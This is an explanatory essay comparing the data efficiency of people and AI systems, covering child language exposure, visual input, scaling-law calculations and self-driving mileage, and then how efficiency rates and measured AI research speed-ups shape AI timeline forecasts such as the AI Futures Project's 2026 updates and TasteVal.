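Byrnes objects that counting only real games leaves most of the practice out of the comparison with people. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and other board games from what Byrnes puts at 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had played the rest "in its head", Byrnes would still consider the 40 million an essential fact about how it learned. Someone who replays a chess game mentally gives little attention to anything else, so on this view human imagination replaces some real experience instead of adding to it.

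Another commenter suggested that people may run simulations unconsciously, perhaps much faster than real time. Byrnes finds this implausible, and the exchange includes no measurement that would settle the question.

The case for counting only real experience is practical. A robot that learns by trial and error wears out, breaks things and can't run faster than real time. If imagined practice cuts its real practice from a thousand hours to ten, the developer saves that time whether or not the robot learns the way a person does. Byrnes accepts that such methods help when compute is plentiful and data is scarce, and objects only to using them to compare machines with people.

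How we should count play therefore depends on the purpose. To forecast when robots will become practical, we should count only real experience as data and treat imagined practice as compute, like the hundreds of passes through the same text in NanoGPT Slowrun. To compare how well people and machines learn, we need to report the amounts of both real and imagined play. Imagined play can help a program work out the consequences of the rules it has learned, but it can't reveal a rule that real play gave no hint of.

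### From closed games to open-ended work

The 26 games in Atari 100k are among the easier Atari games, since they don't require advanced exploration or memory, as Feigenbaum and colleagues note. Their rules never change, the score shows how well the player is doing, and a failed attempt does no harm. Performance can drop quickly as a game gets larger. After a million steps, the program in *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* earned 72% of the available reward in Craftax-classic, more than the 65% that human experts earned. In the full version of Craftax, which has more levels, items and enemies, it earned 7%.

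A world model for office work would need to predict how a customer will respond to an offer, or whether a colleague will spot an error. The LessWrong essay acknowledges that the impressive results come from "tightly bounded environments" and that nobody has demonstrated a world model as general as a large language model. AI companies mostly use reinforcement learning where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming. In programming, they can run the code a model has written, which usually takes less compute and is more accurate than predicting what the code would do.

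Dreamer 4 provides some evidence that world models could become broader. Its model had mouse and keyboard records for only 100 of its 2,541 hours of video, but it learned most of what it would have learned about the effects of actions from complete records. It also predicted those effects fairly well in two regions of Minecraft for which it had only video. World models might therefore be able to learn much about how the world works from ordinary video, which is plentiful. Developers would still need a way to tell the program when it had succeeded. Hafner and colleagues could use the game's record of events for this, but most open-ended work has no such record.

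## How much data people learn from, and whether size explains the gap

Comparisons of people and programs on games cover a few hours of practice. A more common comparison covers the language a person encounters over a lifetime. People learn to talk, read and reason from a few hundred million words at most, while developers train leading models on tens of trillions of tokens. Some commentators conclude that machines learn badly. Others think the word count leaves out most of what people learn from, including what they see and inherit, and ignores the size of the brain.

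### Words heard and read

Researchers estimate how much speech children hear by recording them for whole days. In *Growing Up in a Digital World*, 84 two-year-olds heard an average of 17,267 words a day from adults, with a range of about 4,000 to 34,000. The average comes to about 6 million words a year. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) uses an estimate of 2 million to 7 million words a year, which gives 24 million to 84 million by age 12. The BabyLM organisers rounded this up to 100 million.

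Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, gives wider bounds. A child surrounded by little speech might hear 30 million words by age 20, while one who hears a million words a month and later reads two or three books a week might reach 400 million. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate of 350 million by college age. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes 2,000 words an hour and gets about 200 million by adulthood. Reasonable central figures are therefore 100 million words by age 12 and 200 million by age 18, though either could be several times too high or too low.

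*Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, the LessWrong essay to which Byrnes replied, lists training sets of 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Qwen3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Dwarkesh Patel says leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. A 12-year-old has processed about 100 million words, or about 133 million tokens. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens has processed over 100,000 times as much, and one trained on 40 trillion about 300,000 times as much. The LessWrong essay describes the difference as roughly four orders of magnitude, but its figures give more than five. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) calculates that a person hearing 30,000 words a day would need about 820,000 years to hear 9 trillion tokens.

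The factor of 10^5 to 10^6 is a ratio of total data, not a data-efficiency multiplier, because models and people don't end up with the same abilities. A model can answer questions on more of law, medicine and programming than any person can. Matching only a 12-year-old's knowledge would take much less text, though probably still far more than the 12-year-old heard. Frank observes that models trained on human amounts of text produce incoherent continuations at best. Calculating a fair multiplier would require giving children and models the same tests, which is difficult because most tests for children involve pictures, objects or people, and the tasks are usually simpler and come with more help than those given to models.

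### What the eyes add

Children also see, hear and touch the things that words refer to. In a 2024 interview, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Meta, explained his estimate of how much data vision adds (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second, so about 10^15 bytes have reached the child's brain through the eyes. A language model's training set of 10^13 tokens, at two bytes each, is 2 × 10^13 bytes, so the child has taken in about 50 times as much data as the model.

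LeCun later revised his numbers. In The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he puts all the text on the internet and a four-year-old's visual input at about 10^14 bytes each. This removes the 50-fold advantage, but he still concludes that most knowledge of the world comes from watching it.

The lower visual figure is easier to defend. The original figure assumed that each of 2 million nerve fibres carries 10 bytes, or 80 bits, a second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes a better estimate, for which Koch and colleagues recorded from the cells that send signals out of a guinea pig's retina. They scaled the result to the million such cells in a human eye and got about 10 million bits a second, or 10 bits per fibre. Other measurements are of the same order of magnitude. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense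 coding in the mouse retina* reports 7.5 bits a second per cell in awake mice, and *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* cites averages of 13 and 21 for two groups of guinea-pig cells.

The LessWrong essay redoes LeCun's calculation with 10 bits per fibre. It adds only 20% for the second eye, since both eyes see nearly the same scene, and assumes 200 million waking seconds by age 12. For the text, it assumes 40 trillion tokens with about 4 bits of information each, or 1.6 × 10^14 bits in total. The table applies the same method to other published rates.

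| What the rate describes | Bits per second | Bits by age 12 | Compared with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All senses, high estimate | 10^9 | 2 × 10^17 | 1,250× |
| Both optic nerves, LeCun in 2024 | 1.6 × 10^8 | 3.2 × 10^16 | 200× |
| Both optic nerves, from cell recordings | 1.2 × 10^7 | 2.4 × 10^15 | 15× |
| Optic nerve, low estimate | 10^6 | 2 × 10^14 | 1.3× |
| Signals reaching the input layer of the visual cortex | 10^4 | 2 × 10^12 | 0.01× |

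Xie and Alanwar cite the high estimate, and the last two rates come from *The restless brain*. The middle row has the best support because it is based on recordings from individual cells. Counting the text at its storage size of 16 bits per token lowers the ratio from 15 to about 4. Visual input by age 12 is therefore probably within about a factor of ten of a large text corpus.

Dwarkesh Patel gets a very different answer by counting tokens. He estimates that everything a person senses by adulthood amounts to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, hundreds of times less than a model's training text. At the retinal rate in the middle row, if the total were 100 billion tokens, each would have to represent about 45,000 bits. That may be reasonable, because someone who sits in the same room for an hour sees almost nothing new after the first minute. The two estimates differ mainly in how much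 of this repetition they remove, and neither is based on a measurement of it. Byrnes adds that a fair comparison would also count the pictures and video that developers use to train models.

### Learning without sight or hearing

Byrnes and Dwarkesh Patel both point out that blind people are as intelligent as anyone else, and conclude that people's large intake of sensory data is not what makes them good learners. If visual data explained why people need so few words, people born blind should need many more.

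Research on adults mostly supports them. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (Campbell, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which blind and sighted adults judged the similarity of words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" almost identically. The remaining differences are in the details. Both groups agree that elephants are larger than cows, but in a study that *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* cites, only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows.

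Blind children often acquire this knowledge more slowly, however. Campbell and colleagues compared 36 blind children with sighted children who could say as many words. The blind children averaged 32 months of age and the sighted children 24. Part of this difference comes from the sample, which included no sighted child over 30 months, but earlier work had also found that most blind toddlers have delayed vocabularies. Grammar seems less affected. The review *Autistic-Like Features in Visually Impaired Children* reports no significant difficulties with sentence structure, though blind children start using pronouns late. So sight appears to speed up early word learning by months, rather than by a factor of a thousand.

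Access to language seems to matter more than access to sound. Deaf children who get fluent sign language or working hearing devices early, for example before six months, develop better language skills than those who get them later. Dwarkesh Patel argues that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens and still develop full general intelligence. But he gives no count, and a deaf child of fluent signers may see about as much language as a hearing child hears.

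Byrnes extends the argument to deafblind people, which is harder to defend. Costain and Rose (2026), in *Bodily-sensory modalities are linguistic modalities*, explain that most people who are deafblind from birth never acquire a shared language, spoken or signed. Those who become deafblind later already have one, but they also had years of sight or hearing. Deafblind people are therefore not good evidence that a person can do without both senses from birth. They don't prove that sensory data is essential either, because Costain and Rose define deafblindness from birth partly by the lack of enough access for language to begin, and most people with the condition have other disabilities.

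Blind people still get plenty of data from their other senses. Byrnes recalls, without having checked, that more than 99% of sensory input is visual. Xie and Alanwar cite older estimates of 10 million bits a second for vision, 1 million for touch and 100,000 each for hearing and smell, which would make vision about 89% of the total. By those estimates, a blind child still takes in slightly more information by age 12 than a 40-trillion-token corpus contains. The evidence from blindness shows that people don't need most of their sensory bits, but it can't show how well they would learn from words alone.

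### What evolution could have supplied

A common explanation for why models need more data than people is that people start with the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while a model starts from random numbers. Dwarkesh Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes and a leading model at terabytes.

The genome is smaller still. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each one of four possibilities and so carrying 2 bits, for a total of 750 megabytes. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, according to the LessWrong essay. Even if the entire genome described only synapses, it would have one bit for every 25,000 of them, so people must acquire nearly all the detailed settings of their brains during their lives.

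This rules out inherited parameters, but genes could still help people learn from less data. The program that defines a neural network and its training is also tiny compared with the trained network, yet a better program can greatly reduce the data it needs. Genes could specify a learning rule, a rough wiring plan, or a tendency to treat the world as made of solid objects and purposeful agents. Frank lists both built-in knowledge and built-in constraints on learning among the possible explanations. Dwarkesh Patel accepts something similar and suggests that evolution found good training settings and goals for learning.

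Innate drives may be one such contribution. The LessWrong essay gives the example of Agent57, a game-playing program that was rewarded during training for reaching unfamiliar situations. It beat the standard human score on all 57 Atari games, including ones where points are so rare that earlier programs had learned almost nothing. So a short rule about what to seek out can make a hard task learnable, though Agent57 still took a lot of play to learn. The essay also warns that evolution tested such drives over an immense number of lifetimes, and that developers might need a lot of compute to find equivalents.

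No one has a good estimate of how much data these inherited advantages save. Dwarkesh Patel also replies that evolution can't explain why developers hire hundreds of experts to teach an already trained model one more skill. But the spending on experts doesn't show how many examples the model needs.

### Twenty hours of driving

LeCun and Dwarkesh Patel both say that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, which is 600 miles at 30 miles an hour. According to the LessWrong essay, Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver, and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised system. These distances are about 330,000 and 17 million times the teenager's.

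The teenager also has 16 years of experience with how objects move and how other people behave. Dwarkesh Patel argues that even if we count all of it, the companies needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. Sixteen years contain about 90,000 waking hours. At 30 miles an hour, Tesla's total mileage is about 330 million hours of driving, or 3,700 times as many, which fits his claim. Waymo's is 6.7 million hours, only about 75 times as many, although Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. These totals don't show how much data the companies needed, because most of the miles come from using the systems. A company also has to make serious accidents much rarer than a new driver has to.

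The LessWrong essay attributes much of the difference to hardware. The computer in many Teslas has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The brain has nearly 5,000 times as many synapses, and a smaller model needs more data to perform as well as a larger one. Larger models can help with training in a data centre, but the model that steers has to fit on the car's computer.

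Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of lessons with everything Waymo has collected. A fairer test, in Byrnes's view, would give a general learning program 18 years of varied experience from videos, books, games and virtual worlds, then 30 hours in a real car. Byrnes says no known program would then drive as well as a person, or a company would already have taken this much easier route. The essay's author replies that such a model would be too big for a car, and puts the chance at 60% that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2 could match human drivers after about two years of varied real driving. Two years is thousands of hours, so even this optimistic guess leaves a large gap if we count only time at the wheel.

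### How much data a larger model would save

Larger models reach the same loss with less data, and the brain is larger than any current model if each synapse is counted as one parameter. Dwarkesh Patel compares the brain's 100 trillion synapses with about 5 trillion parameters in a leading model, while the LessWrong essay uses 150 trillion synapses and a rumoured 10 trillion parameters. These figures would make the brain 15 to 20 times as large.

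The scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β allows us to calculate what that is worth. With compute fixed, a developer who makes a model 1% larger must train it on about 1% fewer tokens. At the compute-optimal split, the resulting gain and loss cancel exactly, so

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The penalty for limited size is therefore β/α times the penalty for limited data, and the two together come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. An infinitely large model has no size penalty. It can reach the same loss with so little data that the data penalty alone equals the old total. Since that penalty is proportional to 1/D^β, the amount of data falls by a factor of

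(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The factor is about 8.5 with the original exponents from Hoffmann and colleagues (α = 0.34, β = 0.28) and about 7 with the corrected ones from Besiroglu and colleagues (α = 0.3478, β = 0.3658). Dwarkesh Patel rounds the limit to 10 and argues that a saving of this size can't explain a gap of thousands or millions of times.

A model that is too small for its training data has more to gain. Suppose a developer uses the same compute to train a model a tenth of the optimal size on ten times the optimal data, which makes 100 times the optimal number of tokens per parameter. The limit then becomes

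(1 + (β/α) × 10^(α+β))^(1/β)

or about 160 with the corrected exponents. This and the other figures in the table are calculations from the formula, not experimental results.

| Starting model | 15 times as many parameters | Infinitely many parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal | 3.9× less data | 7.1× less data |
| 100 times the optimal tokens per parameter | 55× less data | 160× less data |

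The smallest Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, is close to the second case. Cutting its data by a factor of 160 would leave 94 billion tokens, still several hundred times what a person hears growing up. The largest models are probably closer to the first case. A model with 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion training tokens, which Dwarkesh Patel's figures allow, would have the recommended 20 tokens per parameter.

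### Where the formula may fail

A brain with 150 trillion synapses that learns from 200 million words gets about one word per million synapses. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to models trained at ratios of text to parameters millions of times higher, so applying it to a brain extrapolates far beyond their data. The law may also overestimate how well large models perform, because it leaves out an effect found by Xu and colleagues, that a shortage of text hurts larger models more.

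The bound also applies only to the training recipe behind the fitted constants. For an infinitely large model and 200 million tokens, the corrected law predicts a loss of 3.73, almost the same as the limit of 3.75 that Kim and colleagues estimated for their standard recipe. Their best recipe reduced the text needed by a further factor of 5.17. Even if that saving combined fully with the factor of 7 from size, the total would be only about 37. But a different way of learning could have different exponents, and when exponents are small, a modest change in them has a large effect on the amount of data needed.

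A more basic problem is that equal loss doesn't mean equal ability. According to the LessWrong essay, language models were already better than people at predicting the next token in 2022. A 12-year-old would do badly on that test and still reason better than a small model that did well. We therefore can't use the formula directly to estimate how much text a very large model would need to reason like a child. Some abilities might appear at a particular size or loss, or depend on size in a way that the average loss doesn't show, and GPT-3's larger versions did gain more from examples in the prompt.

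Counting synapses is less informative than it seems. A synapse may do more than a parameter. In an experiment the LessWrong essay cites, researchers needed a network of five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of one brain cell. But they didn't test how many brain cells it would take to imitate an artificial network, and much of the cell's complexity may play no role in computation. Byrnes compares the cell to a transistor, which engineers describe with 22 parameters although a computer uses it only as a switch.

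This uncertainty hardly affects the data bound, because even if each synapse were worth a thousand parameters, a compute-optimal model would need at most seven times less data. The synapse count shows that the brain is large enough for size to help, and that people combine a very large network with little data, the opposite of a small model trained on a huge corpus. It doesn't show that a transformer with as many parameters would learn like a person.

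### What remains unexplained

Experiments that give children and models similar data avoid some of these problems. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) analysed parents' repeated reports on the vocabularies of 1,841 children up to three years old. It estimates an exponent for how fast a child's accumulated evidence for a word grows with age. If every word heard counted equally, the exponent would be 1, and the odds of a child saying a given word would rise by a third between 18 and 24 months. The estimates were between 10.6 and 13.3, and with an exponent of 11 those odds rise about 24-fold.

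Frank trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about what a three-year-old has heard. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while an older child may pick up "ibex" after hearing it a few times at the zoo. The models showed no such acceleration, and their exponents stayed near 1. Frank suggests that children use the language they already know to interpret new words, and that their memory and processing speed also improve as they grow. The data on children can't separate these causes, and they come from parents' reports of what children say, which also depends on learning to speak. The models also had only transcripts, without the scenes in which the children heard the words.

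In vision, a better method has allowed a model to learn a lot from a child's data. Aw, Kotar and colleagues trained a model on 868 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by 34 young children (*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, 2026). The model is given one frame and a tenth of a slightly later one, and learns to predict the rest of the later frame. A researcher can then find an object's outline by shifting one small patch of the object in the input and checking which other parts the model predicts will move too.

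The model picked the more distant of two points over 90% of the time, and it rivalled several systems trained on human labels at tracking motion and finding objects. Training on 132 hours of video from one child gave similar results on most tasks. V-JEPA2, an established video model, did clearly worse on a test of simple physical events when trained on the children's video, though it did well with its usual training data. These are basic abilities, and the tests don't cover object permanence, the understanding that hidden objects continue to exist. But some of the apparent need for data in vision came from the methods used.

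Dwarkesh Patel is right that, if the scaling law holds, a larger model of the current kind would not close a gap of this size. He is also right that genes can't store what developers train into a model. But these points don't show that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether", because the law describes how well models predict text, and nobody has compared how much data people and models need for the same general abilities.

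*Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* is right that the most dramatic ratios compare experienced people with untrained programs, or programs that learn from words alone with children who also learn from their senses. Its claim that most of the gap disappears on inspection is less well supported. It doesn't estimate how much of the gap most of its explanations account for, and the methods it cites for reducing the text needed fall far short of closing a 100,000-fold gap. One of these methods, writing new documents from old ones, improved question answering at most about 60% as much as 20 times the real text would have. Evidence from blind people also limits how much of the gap sight can explain.

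Byrnes argues that if no existing program could turn a person's experience into a person's abilities, current methods are missing something, whether or not anyone can express the gap in bits or words. Byrnes grants that a very large language model might in principle be the answer, but doubts it because the brain keeps learning throughout life, plans with a model of the world, and has circuits that look nothing like a transformer's layers. The essay's author agrees that some ideas are missing, particularly for learning world models that carry over to new situations, but expects them to resemble known methods and to need more compute. A direct test would need a brain-sized network and a childhood's worth of recordings, but the 868 hours that Aw and colleagues used cover only about three months of waking life.

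## What efficiency rates do in timeline models

To predict dates from efficiency rates, forecasters project how fast the largest training runs will grow and how fast software will improve, then multiply the two to get effective compute. They convert effective compute into ability using a relationship fitted to past models. Then they choose the level of ability that matters and find the year in which the projection reaches it.

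Suppose a leading model can do programming tasks that take a person two hours, and each tenfold increase in effective compute lets it do tasks eight times as long. A thousandfold increase would let it do tasks that take a person about 1,000 hours, or half a working year. If a forecaster thinks an AI that can do such tasks could replace human programmers, they would predict this for the date when effective compute has grown a thousandfold.

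### How much the rate matters

If training compute grows by a factor c each year and compute efficiency by a factor s, a thousandfold gain in effective compute takes

years = ln 1000 / (ln c + ln s)

The table applies this formula to three annual rates of efficiency gain: 1.57×, which Patel and Han measured in small retraining experiments; 3×, which forecasters usually take from the historical record; and 10×, which is Epoch AI's best guess.

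| Growth of training compute | 1.57× a year | 3× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× a year, about the current rate | 3.4 years | 2.6 years | 1.8 years |
| 2× a year | 6.0 years | 3.9 years | 2.3 years |
| None | 15 years | 6 years | 3 years |

The highest and lowest efficiency rates give dates 19 months apart if compute grows fivefold a year, and 12 years apart if compute is frozen. The efficiency rate therefore matters most in forecasts where compute growth slows because chips run short, investors lose patience or governments limit training.

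The forecast date also depends on the chosen threshold. If the required effective compute is ten times higher than the forecaster thought, the date is 10 months later in the first row of the middle column and two years later in the last row.

An efficiency rate that is too low can still make a long-range forecast too late. Ajeya Cotra's "bioanchors" model, which estimated the compute needed for human-level AI by comparison with brains, originally gave a median date of around 2050. Epoch AI cites the writer Scott Alexander's argument that this may have been over a decade too late because Cotra underestimated software progress.

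### Counting growth in compute twice

Multiplying the growth rates of compute and software efficiency assumes that software gains don't depend on compute. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's lead over the LSTM widens with compute. A developer who only enlarges training runs therefore also appears to improve the software, and a forecaster who multiplies that apparent gain by the growth in compute counts part of the growth twice.

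The error could be large. Nobody has tested whether the lead keeps widening at commercial scale as fast as it did in the small experiments. If it does, fivefold annual growth in compute would by itself produce about 2× a year of apparent software progress, and an estimate of 3× a year would include only about 1.5× of new improvement. The thousandfold gain would then take 3.4 years instead of 2.6 if compute kept growing fivefold a year, and 16 years instead of 6 if compute stayed constant.

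The assumed rate of efficiency gains affects proposals to limit training. Forethought discusses a draft international agreement that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. The draft assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, so in five years a run at the cap would match one using 243 times as much compute today. Forethought estimates that with compute held at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency doubles about every 13 months, which would reduce that multiple to about 25. The rate would be different at another level of compute, but Forethought concludes that a cap would work better than its proponents thought, and that they have less reason to restrict research as well.

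The opposite policy, slowing algorithmic research while letting training runs grow, looks harder. *AI 2040*, a plan from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, takes this approach and would let runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035. But Forethought argues that larger runs make good algorithms easier to notice. For example, if nobody had invented the transformer yet, even a badly built one would obviously beat an LSTM at today's scale.

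All this evidence comes from pretraining. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers also works much better at scale, but nobody has measured how its compute multiplier changes.

### Whether AI research could accelerate itself

If AI systems take over AI research, better software could produce better researchers, who would produce better software. Whether this loop speeds up or dies away depends on a number called the returns to software research, r:

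compute efficiency ∝ (cumulative research effort)^r

If doubling all the research ever done doubles compute efficiency, r is 1. If it quadruples efficiency, r is 2.

To see why 1 is the threshold, suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that research speed rises in proportion to efficiency. Each doubling of cumulative research requires twice as much work as the one before, but the AI researchers are 2^r times as fast, so it takes 2^(1−r) times as long. With r at 1.5 and a first doubling of 12 months, the next ones take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. With r at 0.7, they take 14.8, 18.2 and 22.4 months, so software keeps improving but at a falling rate. If r stayed above 1, the formula would give infinite efficiency in a finite time, so r must eventually fall, even if it starts high.

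Researchers estimate r from the past by comparing how fast efficiency and research effort grew:

r = ln(yearly growth in efficiency) / ln(yearly growth in cumulative research)

If cumulative research tripled every year, an efficiency gain of 1.57× a year would give an r of 0.4, 3× would give 1.0, and 10× would give 2.1. Uncertainty about the historical rate is therefore enough to move r from well below the threshold to well above it.

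According to Epoch AI, some published estimates of r are above 1 and others below, and some assume efficiency gains of 3× a year. Anson Ho, who wrote the review, thinks 10× is more accurate and that using it would raise r several-fold. Under the formula above, r would only roughly double, and even that assumes efficiency was also growing 10× a year in the period the research figures cover. Ho is unsure that it was, because progress may have sped up as post-training recently grew.

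Dependence on scale lowers the estimate again. If larger training runs produced part of the measured gain, the formula wrongly attributes that part to researchers. In the illustration above, where only 1.5× of a 3× yearly gain was new, r would fall from 1.0 to about 0.4. Ho knows of no model of a software explosion that counts growth in training compute as a source of software progress.

Ho concludes that such an explosion is less likely than it seemed before the review, but still gives about a 15% chance to an extreme version, in which software improves by five orders of magnitude in a year. One reason not to rule it out is that improvements in data may depend less on scale. For example, AI researchers might make rapid progress by building better training environments, without larger training runs.

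Forethought adds that dependence on scale could also make an explosion more likely. If each new level of compute opens up improvements that were useless before, AI researchers working with runs of 10^32 FLOP might find many improvements that nobody could find at 10^27, even if compute then stopped growing. This is a good reason to be less certain about r, but it isn't evidence that r is high, since nobody knows how many such improvements exist.

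### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has one of the most detailed timeline models. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model originally used task length to estimate how much effective compute this milestone requires (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). The evaluation group METR measures task length by timing people on programming tasks and finding the length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. The efficiency rate helps determine how quickly effective compute grows toward the required level, which is estimated from this benchmark.

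The results of timeline models are sensitive to the benchmark. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, after the group shortened its estimate of the doubling time of task length from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months.

By August the group had become dissatisfied with task length as a measure. Nobody knew what length would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would, and people disagreed about whether the trend would steepen. The group now preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The group extrapolates the uplift minus 1. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, they will work twice as fast after six months, three times after a year and five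 times after 18 months.

Then in November the group brought its forecasts forward sharply, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data on model performance, training compute and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

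Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They consider this speed-up much more significant than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on things that faster employees can't supply, such as compute for experiments.

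They then used several methods to forecast the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones.

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that employees report | Mid-2028 |
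| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per point of general capability | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assuming a software explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| The full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All the forecasters now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

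These methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Several depend on Anthropic's data or on employees' estimates of their own productivity, and most extend a trend that has lasted only months. If the speed-up was only 1.2-fold in May, the full model's date moves later, because a speed-up that small implies slower growth than in most simulations that reach 1.7-fold.

Outsiders also can't check the central estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Lorica reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4× when models from other companies are included. If 1.4× were right and AI accounted for 80% of it on a logarithmic scale, AI would be making progress about 1.3× as fast, rather than 1.7×.

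Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is not surprised by the result and thinks those who were had misjudged the evidence already available. One of them, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15× to 1.3× in 2026. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and otherwise no change of pace. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend, and adding recent ones raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7× to about 1.9×.

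### Comparing AI and people with equal resources

A more direct way to test whether AI can speed up research is to give AI and people the same problem and the same resources. In July 2026 METR proposed doing this with equal budgets to find an AI agent's expenditure horizon, the budget above which people achieve more than the agent for the same money. People do better at larger budgets because agents typically make cheap progress at first and then run out of ideas, while people start slowly but keep making progress.

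METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. From interviews with contestants, it estimated that each further 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour. In runs that cost over $10,000, the agents it tested had horizons between $0 and $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no real improvement, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did. The result is modest for AI, but people had already spent a long time optimising this program, and stronger models have come out since.

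*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) instead gives every attempt the same compute for experiments, 40 hours of chip time. A model or a human expert chooses experiments for one of eight AI research tasks, such as selecting pretraining text. The same coding agent runs every experiment on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports the result, so the test-taker's programming skill hardly matters. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each task.

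If the expert needed 40 chip-hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. This multiplier counts compute used for experiments, whereas the multipliers in earlier sections count compute used to train a model to a fixed ability. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its advantage might have been larger with equal budgets, since an average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Opus 4.8, one of the better models in METR's test, scored only 0.84.

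The trends are more striking than the level, because two measures from the same runs show different rates of growth. The leading models' multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores, measured from a weak baseline and ignoring the compute used, have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can be right because an expert's score rises slowly towards the end of an attempt, so a slightly better model can reach the same score many hours sooner.

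Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions. Neither these nor the experts' submissions contained a component absent from the published literature. A bigger concern is that the tasks come with a fast and accurate score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four tasks, two models' multipliers roughly halved, though the sample was too small to be sure of the drop. The experts never attempted this version and might also have done worse.

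TasteVal puts its trend into the AI Futures Project's August model to show what it could mean for timelines. Kokotajlo's settings had research taste doubling about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, while TasteVal suggests every 4.6 points. Using the faster rate moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028 and raised the chance of it arriving before 2030 from 46% to 69%. The paper calls this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that skill at choosing which problems to work on improves just as fast, though TasteVal doesn't measure that skill.

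TasteVal also applies its research taste trend to an economic model by Cunningham and colleagues, in which AI progress sustains itself if each point of capability increases effective research effort by about 17%. Cunningham and colleagues estimated an increase of about 9% from reported uplift, without including research taste. With TasteVal's trend added, progress sustains itself over most of the range considered plausible, but only if AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the money still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

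### Data efficiency as a hidden assumption

None of the methods in the AI Futures Project's November update uses data efficiency as an input. Effective compute includes any past gains from data efficiency, but it doesn't measure how much text the projected training runs would need.

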